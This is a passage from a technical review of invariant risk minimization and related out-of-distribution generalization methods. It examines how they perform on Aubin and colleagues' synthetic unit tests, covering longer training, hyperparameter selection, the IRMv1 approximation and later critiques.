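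But the same theorem also shows that ERM and IRM both succeed, even with some weight on the spurious features, if new environments contain only combinations of invariant and spurious features that occurred in training. The unit test nearly meets this condition, because shuffling puts cows on sand and camels on grass, and training already contained about 900 such examples. An exact solution of ERM or IRM would therefore pass Example 2, apart from the tails of the Gaussian noise, which the theorem excludes by assuming bounded features.

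So the theorem does not account for the reported errors. They come from predictors that still misclassify about 3% of the training data, and these are not solutions of ERM or IRM in the theorem's sense. The failure on Example 2 is mainly a failure of training. Ahuja and colleagues note that in simple cases like the two-variable example, gradient descent eventually finds the ideal classifier, but extremely slowly. Their theory describes a harder test, where the background is new, as when a cow appears on a beach.

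### Penalizing variance

To choose among the perfect predictors, Ahuja and colleagues use the information bottleneck principle, which favors representations that keep what is relevant to the label and discard as much of the rest as possible. In the two-variable example with $p^e = 0.9$, a representation that keeps both inputs has an entropy of about 1.47 bits, while $X_{\text{inv}}$ alone has 1 bit and still gives zero error. Entropy is difficult to minimize directly, but limiting the variance of a continuous variable also limits its entropy, because a Gaussian has the highest entropy for a given variance. In practice, IB-IRM therefore adds the variance of the representation, with weight $\gamma$, to the IRMv1 objective for each environment as the term $\gamma\, \mathrm{Var}(\Phi)$. IB-ERM is the same method without the gradient penalty.

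Ahuja and colleagues prove that IB-ERM and IB-IRM, in their ideal form with entropy, succeed when the invariant features are fully informative, even if the spurious features later take new values. The proof assumes that the spurious features are a linear function of the invariant ones plus independent noise, so any predictor that uses them carries this noise in its output. Replacing the spurious features with their linear part removes the noise and lowers the entropy without adding errors. For regression with partly informative invariant features, IRM and IB-IRM succeed given enough varied environments, while ERM and IB-ERM fail. IB-IRM is the only one of the four methods with a guarantee in both cases, and Ahuja and colleagues recommend it when the case is unknown.

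Their average errors on the cows and camels test were:

| | 3, plain | 3, scrambled | 6, plain | 6, scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| IB-ERM | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| IB-IRM | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| ERM | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| IRM | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

IB-ERM practically solves the problem without any invariance penalty. Since the obstacle here is mostly one of training, the variance term probably helps in a simpler way than the theory suggests, by keeping the scores small. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the best score for an animal-only predictor is about 0.4, which takes weights of about 8, and Adam can reach these in 10,000 updates. A theorem by Ahuja and colleagues on speed also supports this explanation. In the two-variable example, by the time IB-ERM has reduced the spurious weight to a thousandth of the invariant one, the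 spurious weight under ERM is still at least 9% of the invariant one.

IB-IRM does as well as IB-ERM on the plain version with three environments but much worse with six. Its average of 0.43, with a standard deviation of 0.11, is about what would result from solving the problem in three or four runs out of 50 and using the background in the others. The two penalties may conflict. For a predictor that is always right, the variance term is lower when scores are small, while the gradient term falls to zero only when scores are very large or close to zero. A random search with 20 trials also covers two penalty weights less thoroughly than one. Ahuja and colleagues attribute a similar shortfall of IB-IRM on an image dataset to tuning, and when they switched the penalties on and off separately with six environments, the variance term helped most on Example 2.

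A guarantee for the combined objective therefore doesn't mean that a trained model gets the benefits of both parts. The combination also did worse than one of its parts on the other tests, though by a smaller margin. With three environments on Example 1, IB-IRM had an average error of 11.68, against 11.15 for IRM and 13.36 for ERM. With six environments on Example 3, it had 0.19, against 0.14 for IRM. IB-IRM also did worse than IB-ERM on two image datasets that Ahuja and colleagues place in the fully informative group. On Terra Incognita, which contains photographs of wild animals from automatic cameras, accuracy was 56.4% for IB-ERM and 54.1% for IB-IRM. On a version of the COCO object photographs with coloured backgrounds, it was 31.7% for IB-ERM and 25.1% for IB-IRM.

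The bottleneck also depends on the spurious features having higher entropy than the invariant ones. *Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) modifies the cows and camels test so that background and animal always agree in training. With three or six environments, the lowest average error among the methods compared on the plain version was 0.22. The same paper constructs a problem in which the spurious features have lower entropy than the invariant ones, and IB-ERM, IB-IRM, ERM and IRM all fail on it. Minimizing entropy selects the background if it predicts the label perfectly and is simpler than the animal.

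## What the authors concluded and how it has held up

Aubin and colleagues concluded from their default runs that none of the three methods passes all the tests and, more broadly, that the causal learning methods of the time are "unable to capture invariances", even when a problem is linear and has few dimensions. They concede that the problems are synthetic. They invite other researchers to use and extend them, and hope that the tests will become a "standard stepping stone" in the field.

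The authors count a method as passing a test if its error is close to the Oracle's, but they set no numerical threshold. With three environments, they name only IRMv1 and AND-mask as passing, both on Example 1. If a pass had required an error within 10% of the Oracle's in every environment, no method would have passed any test. IRMv1's error was 6% to 7% above the Oracle's in E1 and E2 but four times the Oracle's in E0 (0.20 against 0.05), and AND-mask's error in E0 was twice the Oracle's.

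The paper's broad conclusion goes further than its experiments support. IRMv1 and AND-mask came close to the Oracle on Example 3 once there were about six environments, so "unable" is accurate for the default setting but not for the methods in general.

### Longer training

Koyama and Yamaguchi, who invented IGA, replied by running the published code on the four classification problems, training for 50,000 updates instead of 10,000. They left out Example 1. This is consistent with their stricter definition of invariance, but it also removes the problem on which IGA had done worse than ERM.

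On the cows and camels test, the longer training changed almost everything. These are the average errors with three environments:

| | 10,000 updates, plain | 50,000 updates, plain | 10,000 updates, scrambled | 50,000 updates, scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| AND-mask | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| IGA | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| IRMv1 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

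Aubin and colleagues wrote that ERM absorbs the spurious correlation in every dataset. On Example 2, this was true only because training stopped early. With ten environments, ERM reached an error of 0.00 on both versions.

IGA's improvement is harder to attribute to a single change. Koyama and Yamaguchi also searched values of $\lambda$ from 100 to 1,000, and they trained the size of the gradient step in their objective, which they had not done in the preprint version of their method. They think both the longer training and the trained step size contributed.

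IRMv1 did not improve, even with ten environments. This fits the earlier calculation that its penalty is higher for the right predictor than for the background-only one over most of the weights that training must pass through. IRMv1 with a very small $\lambda$ is nearly ERM, and selection on the validation data would have favored ERM's almost perfect predictor, so the hyperparameter search probably never tried values that small.

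Longer training did not help on Example 3 with three environments. ERM, IRMv1 and IGA all had errors of 0.50, and AND-mask had 0.30 on the plain version and 0.50 on the scrambled one. These errors would be expected if the best solution to the training problem is itself spurious. With seven environments, IRMv1 still had an error of 0.23 on the plain version, hardly better than ERM's 0.26, whereas Aubin and colleagues had found IRMv1 close to the Oracle with about six. Koyama and Yamaguchi used only five data seeds, against 50 repetitions in the original, and their results varied so much between runs that each average is uncertain by about 0.1.

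In a second reply, *Enhancing Unit-Tests for Invariance Discovery*, De Bartolomeis, Orvieto and Parascandolo (2022) report that established algorithms can solve one of the problems with better hyperparameter tuning alone. This was probably Example 2, given the effect of longer training there. They then built harder linear tests, on which AND-mask did best among the methods they tried. They report that an image classification experiment with added spurious correlations supports this result.

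Orvieto and Parascandolo also co-invented AND-mask (Parascandolo et al.). Inventors usually know best how to tune their own method, though that is no reason to dismiss the result. The ranking could also depend on whether a test scrambles its inputs by rotating them. In the table above, scrambling drops AND-mask from a perfect score to the level of the background-only predictor.

### Tuning on data where the shortcut works

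In the unit tests' validation data, the spurious features still help predict the target, so tuning on that data can favor models that rely on them. The Oracle did not have this problem, because the authors shuffled its spurious features in all the data, including the validation data. Part of the gap between a method and the Oracle may therefore come from the selection rule.

Whether IRMv1 appears to succeed can depend on the rule used to select its settings. In the 2019 Colored MNIST experiment, Arjovsky and colleagues chose the settings whose lowest accuracy across the training and test environments was highest, so the test data influenced the choice. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* repeats the experiment with 100 random draws of the settings and training data for each method. IRMv1 had clearly lower test losses than ERM, but selecting on the training environments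 would have picked a network with a higher test loss than always predicting zero.

The timing of the penalty raises the same difficulty. The original IRM code raises $\lambda$ sharply at a fixed point in training, and Koyama and Yamaguchi found that on Colored MNIST this worked only when the jump came between about steps 200 and 300. Adding batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network, made the jump unnecessary. *SAND-mask* (2021), which proposes a variant of AND-mask, argues that there is no sound way to choose such a switching point without representative test data, which is unavailable when a learner faces new conditions.

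Could one hold out a whole training environment instead? A calculation with the one-cause, one-effect regression suggests that this wouldn't be enough. Take the noise variances that fit Example 1, which are 0.01, 2.25 and 4. Fit one predictor to both inputs in two of the environments, and compare it in the third with the stable predictor that uses only the cause:

| Held-out noise variance | Error using both inputs | Error using the cause only |
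|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.01 |
| 2.25 | 0.69 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 1.16 | 4.00 |

Only the quietest environment exposes the shortcut. Both the average and the worst error over the three still favor the predictor that uses it.

The selection rule puts invariance methods at a disadvantage, but a real user would face the same one. This disadvantage matters most for Example 1 and for Example 3 with many environments. In both cases a good invariant solution exists, but selecting on validation data may cause the search to miss it. The disadvantage can't explain the failures on Example 3 with three environments.

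### The idea and its approximation

IRM requires that one final predictor, of any form, be optimal in every environment. IRMv1 only checks whether multiplying all the predictions by a constant would help. Kamath and colleagues work through a case where this difference matters, a simplified Colored MNIST in which the label $Y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The digit $X_1$ differs from $Y$ with a fixed probability $\alpha$, and the colour $X_2$ differs from $Y$ with a probability $\beta_e$ that depends on the environment.

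With $\alpha = 0.25$ and training environments at $\beta_e = 0.1$ and $0.2$, as in the original experiment, IRMv1 with a strictly enforced constraint finds the right predictor, which uses only the digit. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta_e = 0.2$ and $0.25$, it does not. The squared losses (halved, as in the paper) are:

| | $\beta_e = 0.2$ | $\beta_e = 0.25$ | New environment, $\beta_e = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
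| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1, strict constraint | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always zero | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

IRMv1 relies on the colour more than ERM does, and its reliance grows with $\lambda$. Adding environments doesn't help if they all have $\beta_e$ below 0.28.

Bottou sent Kamath and colleagues a closed-form analysis of these solutions. One can derive them in a few lines. Let the prediction be $uX_1 + vX_2$, and write $a = 1 - 2\alpha$ and $b_e = 1 - 2\beta_e$ for the correlations of the digit and the colour with the label. The penalty is zero when

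$$u^2 + v^2 + 2uv\,a\,b_e = u\,a + v\,b_e$$

For this to hold at two different values of $b_e$, the terms with $b_e$ must cancel separately, so $2uva = v$ and $u^2 + v^2 = ua$. One solution is $v = 0$ and $u = a$, the predictor that uses only the digit. But there is another pair:

$$u = \frac{1}{2a}, \qquad v^2 = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{4a^2}$$

These exist only if $a^2$ is greater than one half, meaning $\alpha$ is below 0.146 or above 0.854. Kamath and colleagues report the same limits. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the weights are 0.625 on the digit and plus or minus 0.33 on the colour.

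The full form of IRM rules out this predictor. When the digit and the colour are both $+1$, the average label is 0.946 in the first training environment and 0.929 in the second, so no single final predictor is exactly right in both. IRMv1 does not detect this difference because it checks only the predictor's overall scale, and the errors cancel there.

This gap does not explain the failures on Example 3 with three environments, because the full version of IRM would accept the same spurious combination.

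On Example 2, the full version of IRM would reject the background-only predictor, since an animal on grass is a cow with probability 0.89 in E0 and 0.996 in E2. IRMv1 with a strict constraint would also reject it, because the best scale for the predictor's scores differs across the three environments (2.9, 3.5 and 4.6). IRMv1 is weak on this problem because it uses a soft penalty, which these differences change very little.

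Enforcing the constraint strictly on real samples can also rule out every useful predictor. Kamath and colleagues took three environments in which IRM finds the right predictor and changed the probabilities by at most 0.005 to imitate sampling noise. After that change, the only predictor that satisfied IRMv1's strict constraint was the one that always outputs zero. $\lambda$ must therefore be large enough to exclude spurious features but small enough to tolerate noise, which makes tuning harder to avoid.

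Kamath and colleagues also constructed a case in which the full version of IRM selects the wrong predictor. The case has two invariant features. A predictor based on the first always has a loss of 0.47, while a predictor based on the second has a loss of $0.47 + 0.09\,\theta$, where $\theta$ varies between environments from $-1/6$ to $1/3$. If $\theta$ is negative in every training environment, IRM selects the second predictor, although its loss can rise to nearly 0.50 in other environments. However, *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization* gives sufficient conditions on the training distributions and the size of the representation under which the original two-level problem does minimize out-of-distribution error.

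The originators of IRM took part in this criticism. Besides Bottou's analysis, Kamath and colleagues thank Arjovsky, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz for discussions.

### Image data and recent work

Shortly before the unit tests appeared, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared methods on realistic data in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). According to Kamath and colleagues' summary, ERM with current models and data augmentation matched the state of the art. In both this comparison and the unit tests, invariance methods had no dependable advantage over ERM. But the comparison can't confirm why the methods failed, because nobody knows which features of a photograph are spurious as surely as they do for ten generated numbers.

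Five years later, the comparison with ERM still looked similar. Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, write that variants of IRM often fail to outperform well-tuned ERM, although the study they cite for this is the one from 2020. Their own contribution is a theorem about why IRMv1 doesn't reliably reach invariance. Suppose that the total training error is at most $\delta$, and that the gradient with respect to the dummy multiplier changes at a rate of at most $L$. Then in every training environment

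$$\left| \nabla_w R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \right|^2 \le 2L\delta$$

When an error that can't be negative is close to zero, its slope must also be small unless the error curves sharply. So once a model fits the training data well, the penalty is small whichever features it uses. This problem is worse for large neural networks, which can fit their training data almost perfectly, than for the ten-weight predictors in the unit tests.

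The bound is loose for Example 2. It allows a background-only predictor with scores of plus and minus 3.5 to have an average penalty of up to about 0.8, but the actual penalty is about 0.003. Low training error therefore only partly explains why IRMv1 accepts the background in this example. The background is also about equally reliable in the three environments, which helps keep the penalty low.

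Yoshida and Slavakis propose squaring the gradient for each example before averaging, then giving extra weight to the environments with the largest penalties. This simulates environments more extreme than those in the training data. They report better results than existing IRM variants on small synthetic problems and four image datasets. But when the target is noisy, as in Example 1, individual examples have nonzero gradients even under the right predictor, so the new penalty is no longer zero for that predictor.

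Invariance penalties might also suppress useful features. In *DivIL*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested this with eight invariant and eight spurious inputs. The invariant inputs had means of plus or minus 10, depending on the label, and standard deviations from 0.1 to 5. The spurious inputs pointed to the wrong label in 30% of the training examples and 70% of the test examples. They trained a small neural network with IRMv1 and with VREx, a method that penalizes differences in error between environments. They then fed the network one group of invariant inputs at a time, with the other inputs set to zero, and measured the size of the resulting representation.

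Across ten random seeds, both methods responded much less to some invariant inputs than to others. The authors call this over-invariance and argue that it can hurt performance on new data. But in this simulation, a single input with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 0.1 determines the label, so a network can neglect the rest without losing accuracy unless that input becomes unreliable. The simulation also has no baseline trained with ordinary ERM, which might be just as selective.

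### Use of the tests

The tests became a common diagnostic in invariance research in 2021 and 2022, but researchers did not agree on standard settings. Besides Koyama and Yamaguchi, other groups used them to present new algorithms, namely invariant-feature subspace recovery and the information bottleneck methods.

Most groups also changed the problems or the training settings. This partly answers Aubin and colleagues' request for extensions, but it makes results from different papers hard to compare. For example, with three environments, ERM's error on the plain version of Example 2 is 0.42 in the original paper and in the rerun by Ahuja and colleagues, but 0.02 in the runs by Koyama and Yamaguchi.

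The public code also made it easy to reuse old results. Wang and colleagues adopted the code and the search over 20 settings, and copied the published errors of ERM, IGA, IRMv1 and the Oracle on Examples 2 to 3s instead of rerunning those methods. Their method's large lead on Example 2 is therefore over ERM trained for 10,000 updates, and most of it would probably disappear if ERM were trained for 50,000.
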